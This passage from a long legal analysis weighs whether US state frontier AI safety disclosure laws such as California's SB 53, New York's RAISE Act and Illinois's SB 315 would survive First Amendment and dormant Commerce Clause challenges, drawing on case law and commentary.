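|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what a speaker says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
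| Intermediate scrutiny, from *Central Hudson* (1980) | Commercial speech, such as advertising | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review (1985) | Required disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commerce | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

Courts rarely uphold laws under strict scrutiny but usually uphold them under the more lenient *Zauderer* test. That test comes from a case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require that disclosure, reasoning that an advertiser has little legitimate interest in withholding accurate information from customers.

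In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the lenient test. California had required licensed crisis pregnancy centers, which try to dissuade women from having abortions, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Court held that the test did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the centers' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

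Businesses have since argued that a required statement can be true and still too controversial to qualify under *Zauderer*. Rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, are hard to reconcile. In 2019 it upheld a city's rule requiring shops to warn customers about carrying phones close to the body. Later panels rejected cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, a chemical in fried and baked food, because scientists disagreed about the danger. Scientists also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so the later rulings are a problem for frontier laws.

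Some judges think *Zauderer* covers only disclosures that correct a deception. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe this as a minority view, but one that could unsettle product labeling rules generally if more judges adopted it.

### The argument against a required safety framework

A First Amendment challenge to SB 53 or its counterparts would probably run like this:

1. A safety framework is speech.
2. The state compels developers to publish it.
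3. Its content is opinion about contested risks, not plain fact.
4. A court must therefore apply stricter scrutiny than *Zauderer*.
5. The law fails that scrutiny.

A state could answer the first premise by pointing out that a framework is also an operating plan. Employers have to write emergency plans for workplace safety regulators, and hardly anyone regards that as a free speech issue. This argument works well for the duty to follow a framework but less well for the duty to post one on a website, because the posting duty exists to inform readers. For that duty, a state would probably do better to concede the premise.

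The reply to the second premise is that the statutes set the topics but let developers choose the words, so a company may write that it considers a risk small. In *NIFLA*, by contrast, California wrote the notice itself. Letting developers choose the words makes the compulsion milder, but the Ninth Circuit has several times found compelled speech where companies had that choice.

Most of the real disagreement is about whether a framework contains fact or opinion. Suppose a developer publishes these three sentences:

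- "Two outside firms test every model for help with biological weapons before release."
- "We delay release if a model doubles a novice's chance of completing a key laboratory step."
- "We consider the remaining risk acceptable."

The sentence about outside testing states a fact, and the sentence about acceptable risk states an opinion. The rule for delaying release is harder to classify, because the company does have this rule but had to make a judgment about danger to adopt it. Much of what the statutes require in a framework mixes fact and judgment in this way, so the outcome of a challenge could easily depend on how judges classify it.

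### What courts in California have decided

No court has ruled on a frontier safety law, but several have ruled on California laws that require companies to report on other subjects.

| Case | What companies had to disclose | Latest ruling | How close to a frontier law |
|---|---|---|---|
| *X Corp. v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | How platforms define and handle hate speech, misinformation and similar content | Noncommercial speech; likely fails strict scrutiny | Similar in form, different in subject |
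| *NetChoice v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit, 2024) | Risks of online services to children, and plans to reduce them | Likely fails strict scrutiny | Similar in structure, but about harmful content |
| *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (Ninth Circuit, November 2026) | A company's own greenhouse gas emissions | Commercial speech; likely survives intermediate scrutiny | Close to the basic facts in a transparency report |
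| Same case | Climate-related financial risks | Noncommercial speech; likely fails strict scrutiny | Close to a framework or risk summary |
| *xAI v. Bonta* (district court, March 2026; on appeal) | A summary of training data | Likely commercial speech; no injunction | Close to a transparency report |

All of these are rulings on preliminary injunctions, so the judges decided who was likely to win and not who had won.

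*X Corp.* concerned AB 587, which required social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and radicalization. The panel objected that companies had to reveal a "policy opinion about contentious issues". It also suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing content policies. That suggestion helps the legal case for SB 53, because a framework is a developer's policy on its own product. California settled the case in February 2025 and dropped the contested reporting requirements.

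The law in *NetChoice* required online businesses to assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. A frontier law similarly requires developers to identify a risk, assess it and describe their safeguards. But the harmful material in *NetChoice* included other people's lawful speech, and the panel thought the state was making companies censor for it. Keeping a model from helping someone build a nerve agent raises much less concern about censorship.

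The climate case is the newest of the appellate decisions and probably the most important for frontier laws. It concerned two California statutes from 2023, SB 253 and SB 261. Senator Wiener wrote SB 253, the emissions statute, and later wrote SB 53, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). The panel treated reports on a company's own emissions and purchased energy as commercial speech because they were factual and useful to investors. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) quotes the panel's comparison of these reports to "product warnings in capital markets". The panel noted that no company had to accept blame or endorse the state's climate policy.

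The panel reached the opposite conclusion about emissions by suppliers and customers, because these were too remote from the reporting company's own operations. It also found the second statute, SB 261, likely unconstitutional as a whole. SB 261 required companies to report how climate change might affect them financially. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the panel reasoned that companies would have to predict uncertain events, such as future legislation and lawsuits, and say how climate change should influence their strategy. The panel considered these value-laden judgments on a politically contested subject.

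This is a difficulty for SB 53, which also requires predictions. Large frontier developers must explain how they assess the risk of catastrophes that have never happened and summarize their conclusions, under headings set by the state.

But SB 261 asked how outside events would affect a company's business, while a framework describes how a company tests and controls something it makes. Climate policy also divides voters by party much more than the prevention of biological attacks does. The Illinois House passed SB 315 with no votes against it. A judge could reasonably rule either way, and the framework duty looks more vulnerable to challenge after November 2026 than it did in the summer.

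The ruling may not last. The panel was divided, and WilmerHale thought further review likely, with requests for a rehearing by a larger panel due around 23 November. The trial judge had taken a different approach, applying *Zauderer* to the emissions reports and intermediate scrutiny to the risk reports, according to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit's January 9, 2026 Hearing on SB 261*. FBT Gibbons expected the appeal to produce a clearer line between "compelled data and compelled narrative", and a safety framework contains a good deal of both.

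### The xAI case

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, brought the only one of these cases that concerns AI models. It sued on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data, whether it contains copyrighted or personal information, and when the developer collected it.

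Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 on 4 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes the ruling at length. Bernal thought the law likely regulated commercial speech, because the summaries it requires help people choose between models. A buyer might want to know, for example, whether a developer trained a model on medical data. xAI argued that the law really targeted political bias in the data. Bernal found nothing about bias in the law's text and noted that the language xAI relied on came from a labor group that supported the bill.

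California's victory was narrow. Bernal applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility of prevailing" once the parties had gathered more evidence, which might show, for instance, that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

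xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse on 18 November 2026, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could affect SB 53, SB 315 and the RAISE Act. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports California in the case, told Transformer that xAI's chances were "probably pretty low" but that the consequences of losing would be large.

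The climate ruling probably lowers xAI's chances further. A published decision by one Ninth Circuit panel normally binds later panels, and the climate panel treated facts about a company's own operations as commercial speech even though they advertised nothing. Facts about a developer's training data seem to fit that description. The panel left open whether *Zauderer* applies to such disclosures, so the xAI panel could settle it. The answer matters for frontier laws because intermediate scrutiny, the alternative to *Zauderer* here, gives companies a better chance of delaying a law even if they eventually lose.

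The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech group that often sues governments over speech restrictions, filed a brief supporting California against xAI. The institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have "substantial leeway" to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology also filed a brief supporting California, which 28 scholars and civil society groups joined.

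xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, which would violate the Fifth Amendment. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, OpenAI's being especially general, so it may be difficult to show that compliance gives away anything valuable. The same claim would be harder still to make against SB 53, which lets developers redact trade secrets.

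Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind courts in New York or Illinois. In 2009, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld New York City's rule requiring calorie counts in chain restaurants. It applied *Zauderer* even though the city was not correcting a deception. In 2006, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, struck down a state law requiring an "18" sticker on sexually explicit video games, because deciding which games qualified was too subjective. A challenger might therefore prefer to sue in Illinois. The sticker decision may be less helpful against a safety framework requirement, though, because the sticker law imposed the state's standard, while a framework applies the developer's own.

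### Whether the laws would survive stricter scrutiny

The frontier laws would probably survive intermediate scrutiny. Preventing mass deaths is clearly a substantial government interest. The heavier duties fall on a small number of large companies, which write the documents in their own words and may redact secrets.

Strict scrutiny would be much harder for the state to satisfy. A court would surely accept that the state's interest was compelling, and the argument would be about whether the law was narrowly tailored. In the climate case, the panel wanted evidence that disclosure worked, and it credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% where companies had to report their own emissions. No such study exists for safety frameworks, and one would be difficult to conduct because the catastrophes they are meant to prevent have not happened.

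California also argued to the climate panel that it was preventing misleading speech. The panel rejected this argument because the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. To make a similar argument for SB 53, the state would need examples of developers misleading the public about safety, not just a suspicion that they might.

The climate panel thought California had less restrictive options than SB 261, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure. SB 53 is easier to defend on this point because legislators had already found that developers' voluntary disclosure was uneven.

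The panel also suggested that the state could regulate emissions directly. The equivalent for AI would be a law requiring specific safeguards or reasonable care. Industry fought SB 1047 largely because it required reasonable care. A company that defeated SB 53 on First Amendment grounds could therefore push legislators toward the kind of law it likes least.

A broad ruling for the challengers would also affect much more than AI. For example, listed companies' annual reports must describe "risk factors", which are predictions about uncertain events. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer* could constrain disclosure rules across financial, environmental and health regulation. Judges may hesitate to rule that broadly, though the climate panel was willing to do so in part.

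The argument against frontier laws is therefore strong if a court classifies frameworks as noncommercial speech and fairly weak otherwise. A court could plausibly treat them as commercial, because a framework describes a product that companies and governments buy. The best objection is that catastrophic risk falls mostly on people who are not customers. A bank choosing a model for its call center has little reason to ask whether the model could help make a pathogen. The model developer's investors do, since a disaster could ruin the company, and the climate panel accepted investors' need for information as a basis for treating disclosure as commercial.

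### Frameworks, incident reports and false statements

A court would examine each duty in the statutes separately, as the Ninth Circuit did with the two kinds of emissions reports. The requirement to publish basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's release date and languages, is among the disclosure rules least likely to be struck down. The requirement to publish summaries of risk assessments is probably the most vulnerable, because the summaries consist largely of conclusions about future harm.

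A developer that publishes the results of its Illinois audit will be publishing an outside auditor's judgment of it, which may be unflattering. Public companies already publish their financial auditors' opinions, so the requirement is less unusual than it sounds.

Incident reporting requirements are easier to defend under the First Amendment than framework requirements. A developer sends incident reports confidentially to a state agency, and they mostly describe something that has already happened, such as a death after someone stole a model's weights. Airlines and drug makers file comparable reports. Reports about deceptive models are less purely factual because they depend on a judgment about risk.

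However, confidentiality alone does not protect a reporting requirement. The reports on risks to children in *NetChoice* were also confidential. California relied on this, but the panel answered that the First Amendment could still apply when a company had to write something only for the government. In the frontier laws, the closest equivalent to those reports is the regular confidential summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, which contains many predictions.

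Unlike a disclosure requirement, the ban on false statements does not force a developer to say anything. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech, so a state may penalize a developer for telling customers that it ran a safety test it never ran. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who lied about winning a military medal, the Supreme Court held that false statements do not lose protection merely because they are false.

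The ban could therefore cover some protected speech. If a chief executive wrote in a newspaper that AI will never cause a catastrophe, that would be a contribution to public debate, and a state that sued over it would have a serious First Amendment problem. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should prevent most such cases. Even if a court struck down the duty to publish a framework, the core of the ban would probably survive, so developers could say nothing about their safety practices but could not lie about them.

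### What lawyers say about SB 53, and whether anyone has sued

Sokhansanj and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI think that AI transparency laws "are not doomed" but that legislators can no longer assume courts will be lenient. They advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to tie disclosures to the product, and to avoid imposing the government's view of a contested issue. SB 53 does well at tying disclosures to the product and reasonably well at staying neutral. It does less well at asking for facts instead of judgments, because the purpose of the frameworks it requires is to assess risk.

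Shortly before Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, which imposes nearly identical duties, the law firm Akerman concluded that the bill's disclosures "look more like factual information than content regulation" and that the drafters seemed to have written it to survive a First Amendment challenge. Akerman contrasted SB 315 with AB 587, observing that nobody seems to dispute that a policy against mass-casualty risks is important. The contrast is sound, but Akerman wrote several months before the climate ruling, which is now the harder precedent for a state to distinguish.

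Advocates for Self-Government is more pessimistic about these laws. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* puts SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the state laws most open to challenge by the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force. The group favors limited government and considers several constitutional objections together, so its view is weak evidence about the First Amendment in particular.

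As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have filed a First Amendment suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. xAI sued over AB 2013 three days before that law and SB 53 took effect, but it did not challenge SB 53. It later sued over Colorado's AI Act, but that law dealt with discrimination, and the state repealed it before it took effect.

There are several likely reasons no one has sued over these laws yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed laws of this type, and a company that already publishes a framework gains little by suing over the duty to publish one. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and Akerman does not expect courts to consider SB 315 seriously before mid-to-late 2027. A trade association could sue on behalf of its members, as NetChoice did over the children's law. The climate ruling gives such groups a better case than they had when SB 53 took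 effect, so the lack of a lawsuit so far is little evidence that the laws would survive a First Amendment challenge.

### Whether a model is itself protected expression

A separate argument is that code, or an AI model, is itself speech, so a state that restricts its release censors the developer. This argument would matter a great deal to a ban on releasing dangerous models, such as the bans in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, but it has little to do with a requirement to publish a safety framework.

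The argument usually starts with *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program named Snuffle. The government's export rules treated encryption software as a weapon and required a license to publish it online. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, could be expression. It also held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens.

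People often cite *Bernstein* for more than it decided. The panel stressed that it was not treating all software as expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the version that only a machine reads. The court then withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, the government loosened its rules, and no new appellate ruling followed. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent.

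*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is a better guide to how a court might treat a model. The Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it conveyed.

Model weights seem less expressive than either program. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody learns an idea by reading hundreds of billions of numbers. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights mainly give instructions to machines. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the First Amendment case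 against SB 1047 "quite weak", a view its authors shared even though they disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

Other scholars disagree. According to another essay in Lawfare, large language models have a "clear claim" to be pure speech because of how developers make them and what they consist of, though states may still regulate them. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, defends models on two other grounds, arguing that people have a right to receive information whatever its source and that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and design guardrails. Barthold likens these to the choices about what to show users that the Supreme Court treated as expressive in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

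Salib (2024) argues that a model's outputs are not protected speech, since no protected speaker is communicating through them. He still allows some weaker protection, because people use models to speak and learn, as they use loudspeakers. This seems a sensible middle position. A state would struggle to ban a model over political opinions in its outputs, but the developer would not have a free speech right to release a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

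xAI's lawsuits build on the argument about editorial choices. In the AB 2013 case, it claimed that California was indirectly trying to influence the views its models express, and Bernal found no sign of this in the statute. In Colorado, it objected that the state's definition of discrimination forced developers to take sides on a political question. Both complaints concern a model's viewpoints. An objection to rules about biological weapons would need a different basis, because those rules concern what a model enables people to do.

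If courts accepted that guardrails are editorial choices, frontier laws would become somewhat harder to defend, because a required description of a developer's guardrails would look more like the content-policy reports in *X Corp.* Even then, the state could rely on that panel's suggestion that companies may have to disclose policies they already have.

For a ban on release, the consequences depend on how a court classifies the model:

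| If the court finds that | It would probably apply |
|---|---|
| Weights are not speech | No First Amendment test, as with ordinary product safety rules |
| Weights are speech, but the ban targets what the model can do | Intermediate scrutiny |
| The ban depends on the ideas the model expresses | Strict scrutiny |

A ban on models that create an unreasonable risk of mass death mostly targets what a model can do. A state with good test evidence about a particular model would have a fair chance of defending the ban under intermediate scrutiny.

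Requiring advance approval would raise the problem of prior restraint more directly. Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a license requirement for releasing models if it comes with proper procedural safeguards. They distinguish this from a rule classifying AI research as secret, which a court would uphold only to prevent a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Neither SB 1047 nor the first version of the RAISE Act required a license. Developers would have judged the risk themselves and been held accountable afterward, although a court order could still have blocked a release in advance.

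Developers of open models would have the best claim, since they publish their weights. A company that keeps its weights secret and sells access to the model cannot easily argue that a restriction prevents it from publishing them. It would have to base its claim on the model's outputs and its customers' right to receive them.

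## State laws that reach beyond the state

Unlike the First Amendment, which limits every American government, the dormant Commerce Clause limits only the states. Opponents of state frontier AI laws invoke it because developers sell the same model all over the country, so a New York law changes what a company in California or Texas has to do. Some opponents think this makes the laws unconstitutional. Others argue only that one state should not set policy for the whole country, which could be true even if the laws are constitutional.

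Courts inferred this limit from the purpose of Congress's power over interstate commerce, which was to stop trade wars between the states. Before the Constitution, Rhode Island put a special tax on imported New England rum, and Virginia taxed ships arriving from other states.

### Three ways for a state law to fail

Courts almost always strike down a state law that discriminates against out-of-state business. Paul Mezzina, one of three appellate lawyers on the panel in *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives two examples of laws that courts rejected: New Jersey closed its landfills to other states' garbage, and Hawaii gave a tax break to liquor made from Hawaiian produce.

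Courts strike down a state law, even one that treats everyone alike, if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". The test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which Arizona ordered a cantaloupe grower to pack its fruit inside the state, which would have required a $200,000 packing plant the grower did not need. In practice, judges look for extreme cases. Iowa once banned the 65-foot trailers that were standard in the rest of the Midwest, so trucking companies had to drive around the state or move their loads to smaller trucks. The Supreme Court did not believe Iowa's claim that the ban made its roads safer.

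A state also may not control conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders. The Court applied this rule to strike down New York and Connecticut laws that tied local liquor and beer prices to prices in other states. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), it struck down an Illinois law that let a state official review and block corporate takeover bids, which could stop share sales between people with no connection to Illinois.

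### What the pork case left of each rule

The leading modern case is the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California voters had banned the sale in the state of pork from breeding pigs kept in spaces too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost would fall on farmers elsewhere. Producers estimated that the ban would raise their costs by 9.2%. They sued, and the Court ruled against them by five votes to four.

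The case did not change the rule against discrimination. The producers conceded that California treated its own farmers the same as farmers from other states, so they had to rely on their two weaker arguments.

All nine justices rejected the producers' broad version of the rule on out-of-state conduct, which would invalidate nearly any state law that in practice controls commerce in other states. The Court pointed out that many ordinary state laws, including tax, libel and environmental laws, have such effects. Denning's paper on the decision, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), has the phrase "Extraterritoriality Is Dead" in its subtitle.

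That seems slightly too strong. The justices distinguished *Edgar* rather than overruling it, because the Illinois law had directly regulated sales between outsiders, while California regulated only pork sold in California. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, blocked Minnesota from regulating the prices that drug makers charged wholesalers in sales outside the state. American Innovators Network's *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech* cites that ruling as evidence that the rule still has some force.

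Other parts of the Constitution may impose similar limits. William Jay, another panelist, imagined an Idaho law that fined anyone who traveled from Virginia to England and drank a pint there. Idaho has no connection with the trip, so the fine would violate due process. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* concedes that scholars and courts disagree on which provision limits a state's reach, which makes such a claim harder to bring.

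The justices disagreed most about *Pike* balancing, including whether judges can weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral and health concerns, and whether the producers had alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce.

| Justices | Can judges weigh these costs and benefits? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Result they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
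| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the lower court reconsider |

Six justices thought judges could do the weighing, and five thought the burden was substantial. But the producers needed both points to continue their case, and only four justices agreed with them on both, so California won.

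When no single reason for a ruling has a majority, lower courts are supposed to follow the narrowest one that supports the result. Justice Kavanaugh thought this was the finding of no substantial burden. Mezzina agrees there is an argument for this view but thinks a judge may hesitate to follow reasoning that five justices disagreed with.

The question is a little easier for SB 53 because the Ninth Circuit would hear any appeal. That court held in the pork case that higher compliance costs alone are not a significant burden on interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court affirmed its judgment.

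Advocates on opposite sides read *Ross* in much the same way. Brian Frazelle, in *Big Business Loses Dormant Commerce Clause as Tool Against States*, welcomes it as a sign that the doctrine will not become a means of deregulation. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which objects to states imposing their preferences on the national economy, calls it part of a "significant retreat" by the courts. The center's reading is better evidence than Frazelle's because the center had reason to read the decision narrowly.

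### The Andreessen Horowitz argument

In a September 2025 article, Perault and Ramaswamy argued that AI laws could fail in court even after *Ross*. The article focused on Colorado's AI Act, the first version of the RAISE Act, and AB 1018 (a California bill on discrimination by automated systems), rather than SB 53.

The argument is that a New York rule about developing models governs the whole country, because a developer trains a model once, usually in one place, and then offers it everywhere. The developer cannot easily make a separate New York version or guarantee that nobody will use the model in New York. On this view, the rule also imposes costs nationwide, while New Yorkers get little in return because it requires paperwork and not safer products. The burden is then clearly excessive compared with the local benefit.

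Perault and Ramaswamy try to distinguish software from pork. A farmer could raise some pigs to California's standard, stop selling there, or charge Californians more, but they think AI developers have none of these options. A company cannot write a safety plan that covers only the risks in New York. It cannot stop others from bringing an openly released model into the state, even if its license forbids this. And it often cannot raise the price, because many people use AI models for free.

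The point about safety plans is correct, but it helps the challengers less than it seems. Pig farmers also had the option of raising all their pigs to one standard, and a developer can likewise follow one standard everywhere. It can publish a single safety framework for readers in every state. On prices, Perault and Ramaswamy acknowledge that a judge might regard free access as merely a preferred way of doing business, which the Commerce Clause does not protect. Leading developers also sell subscriptions and business services, so they have prices they could raise.

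The article overstates its claim about benefits. It says the RAISE Act contained no provision strengthening protection against unsafe AI, but it had already quoted the act's requirement to "implement appropriate safeguards". The claim fits SB 53 better, which mostly requires disclosure. Still, the pork producers themselves conceded that states may act against health risks that are "imperfectly understood", and catastrophic risk from AI surely fits that description.

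The article also misreads *Ross* in two places. It attributes the finding of no substantial burden to a majority, although five justices disagreed with that finding, and this mistake weakens the article's own case. It also describes the four dissenters as wanting to strike down California's law, when they wanted only to send the case back. Its claim that every open-source developer would have to comply is wrong about the RAISE Act, which from the start covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training.

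Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue in *The Evidence Gap* that judges rarely have the data to compare costs and benefits. They ask whether a law's costs become "clearly excessive" at $2 for every $1 of benefit, or only at $3 or $4. They propose that legislatures publish estimates with each AI bill, that governments review the results every six to twelve months, and that companies report their costs anonymously.

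These are sensible proposals, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim seven months earlier that the costs far outweigh the benefits. A challenger has to prove that a law is invalid, and the Supreme Court wrote in *Ross* that judges should intervene only "where the infraction is clear", so the state should normally win if nobody has good data.

Others argue that the AI market is more national than the pork market. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* says AI involves interstate commerce much more than the technologies of the agrarian and industrial ages did. That description is plausible, but the pork producers lost even though they also described a market so integrated that nearly every hog farmer would have to comply.

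A closer analogy might be transportation, where courts have been stricter with states. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule requiring a particular kind of mudguard on trucks. A truck arriving from a state with a different rule might have needed two to four hours of work at the border. *Ross* distinguished such cases because "pigs are not trucks or trains". That distinction may fit less well for an AI model that thousands of businesses use. But the frontier laws do not yet conflict as the mudguard rules did. A developer that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline.

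xAI made a Commerce Clause claim against Colorado's AI Act in April 2026. It objected that the act applied to any AI system affecting even one Colorado resident, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The Justice Department joined the case on equal protection grounds instead, although President Trump's executive order had told it to bring Commerce Clause challenges as well. Too much should not be read into that choice, because equal protection was an obvious ground for attacking a discrimination law. Colorado's repeal of the act then removed the main reason for a court to decide xAI's claim.

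### Whether a developer can keep its model out of a state

Much of the argument depends on the premise that software goes everywhere, which courts used to accept. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal judge blocked a New York law on online sexual material because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York.

Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that this picture is out of date because online services can now detect where a user is and change what they offer. The essay relies on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check users' ages and remarked on how much the internet had changed. *Paxton* was a First Amendment case, so it does not settle a Commerce Clause question, but a judge could easily apply its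 remark about the internet to one. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* similarly argues that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether services can reliably locate their users.

Mezzina gives the example of California once requiring CNN to caption its online videos. CNN objected that this would regulate the whole internet, and California answered that the company could limit the captions to visitors from California.

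A developer that runs its model on its own servers is in roughly CNN's position and could block users in one state, though imperfectly, while a developer that publishes its model's weights could not. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore answers Andreessen Horowitz's argument well for hosted models but hardly answers it for models with published weights.

Leaving a large state's market may be possible but unrealistic. California has 13% of the consumer pork market, and Justice Kavanaugh thought many farmers could not afford to give that up. Justice Gorsuch replied that this reasoning would give states with small markets more power to regulate than states with large ones.

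### SB 53 under the three tests

No provision of SB 53 limits it to models that a company develops or offers in California. Read literally, it would require a Texas company with no Californian users to publish a transparency report. Courts would probably read it more narrowly. Allon Kedem, the third panelist, expects judges to interpret a law with no stated geographic limit as covering only products used or sold in the state, if this avoids a constitutional problem. California's courts also presume that a statute does not apply outside the state unless the legislature made clear that it does, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). On this reading, SB 53 covers companies that offer models to Californians, including all the leading American developers.

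SB 53 easily passes the test for discrimination against out-of-state companies, because its thresholds are the same for every company and many of those with the heaviest duties are headquartered in California.

The test for outside conduct is harder. Mezzina points out that California banned only the sale of certain pork within the state. If it had instead banned raising pigs cruelly anywhere when the pork later reached California, the law would have directly regulated farmers in Iowa, and Mezzina thinks it would have raised serious questions.

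Parts of SB 53 look more like this second kind of law. It tells developers to write a safety framework and follow it, wherever the work takes place, rather than making the framework a condition of selling access to Californians. The duties on internal use reach furthest. Suppose a company in Austin loses control of a model it has never released, and an employee there is injured. If the company's other products bring it under the law, it must report the incident to California, even though nothing happened in California.

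California can reasonably answer that it is asking a company that does business in the state to report facts about itself. States often require companies to report facts about operations elsewhere, and in 2025 a federal trial judge dismissed a Commerce Clause claim against California's climate disclosure laws, which also cover operations in other states. States may sometimes also punish acts elsewhere that cause harm inside their borders, and a model that escapes its developer's control in Texas could harm people in Los Angeles. This part of the answer is less secure because the harm has not yet happened.

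Under *Pike*, a challenger would first have to show a substantial burden. That would be difficult in the Ninth Circuit, especially since the leading laboratories were publishing frameworks before the law required them.

If a court did reach the weighing, *Pike* could hurt California because it compares the burden on interstate commerce with local benefits, and most of the benefit from preventing a catastrophe goes to people in other states. Suppose SB 53 lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand and costs developers $30 million a year. The expected saving is 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year. If the harm would be spread evenly, California's share is $11 million, since about 11% of Americans live there. The law is then well worth having for the country, but its cost is nearly three times its local benefit.

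Judges do not usually calculate like this, and nobody knows the real numbers. A court would more likely treat preventing mass deaths among Californians as a major benefit without trying to quantify it. SB 53 would therefore probably survive all three tests, though its rules on internal use are more vulnerable to challenge than its rules on released models.

### The amended RAISE Act

New York's act applies to models that a company develops or operates wholly or partly in New York. This makes it easier to defend than SB 53, because its text requires a link to the state and a judge does not have to read one in. The act plainly does not cover a Texas company with no work or users in New York.

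The word "partly" still covers a great deal. If a company in Seattle publishes its weights and a bank in Manhattan runs the model on its own machines, the model is operating partly in New York. Perault and Ramaswamy raised this problem with the original text, and the amendment did not fix it. Mezzina expects courts to ask whether a developer directed its conduct toward the state or whether its product merely ended up there. A developer that advertises to New York banks would have little basis for a challenge, while one that did nothing in New York except fail to stop a download would have a much stronger case.

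Most of the companies the act covers are based elsewhere, but that alone does not make the act discriminatory. In *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred oil producers from running gas stations in Maryland, even though the state had no oil producers and so the burden fell entirely on out-of-state companies.

The exemption for academic research at New York universities is more doubtful because it favors local institutions on its face. A Massachusetts university whose model operates partly in New York does not get it. The Commerce Clause protects nonprofits too. In *Camps Newfound/Owatonna v. Harrison* (1997), the Court struck down a Maine tax exemption that disfavored charities serving mainly people from other states. The flaw probably matters little in practice, because a court could correct the exemption without changing companies' duties.

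Jay had a different worry, that some laws of this kind bar a company from marketing a model anywhere until it has filed disclosures with one state. Jay granted that this might not be a large burden but called it "the camel's nose into the tent", because a company would need New York's or California's permission to do business elsewhere. The laws those two states enacted are milder than Jay's description. Both let a developer publish its transparency report when it releases a model, and neither requires an official to approve it.

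### An invented law that requires approval

Suppose a state went further and barred anyone from releasing a frontier model anywhere in the United States until the state's AI agency had tested and approved it. The agency would have 90 days to decide.

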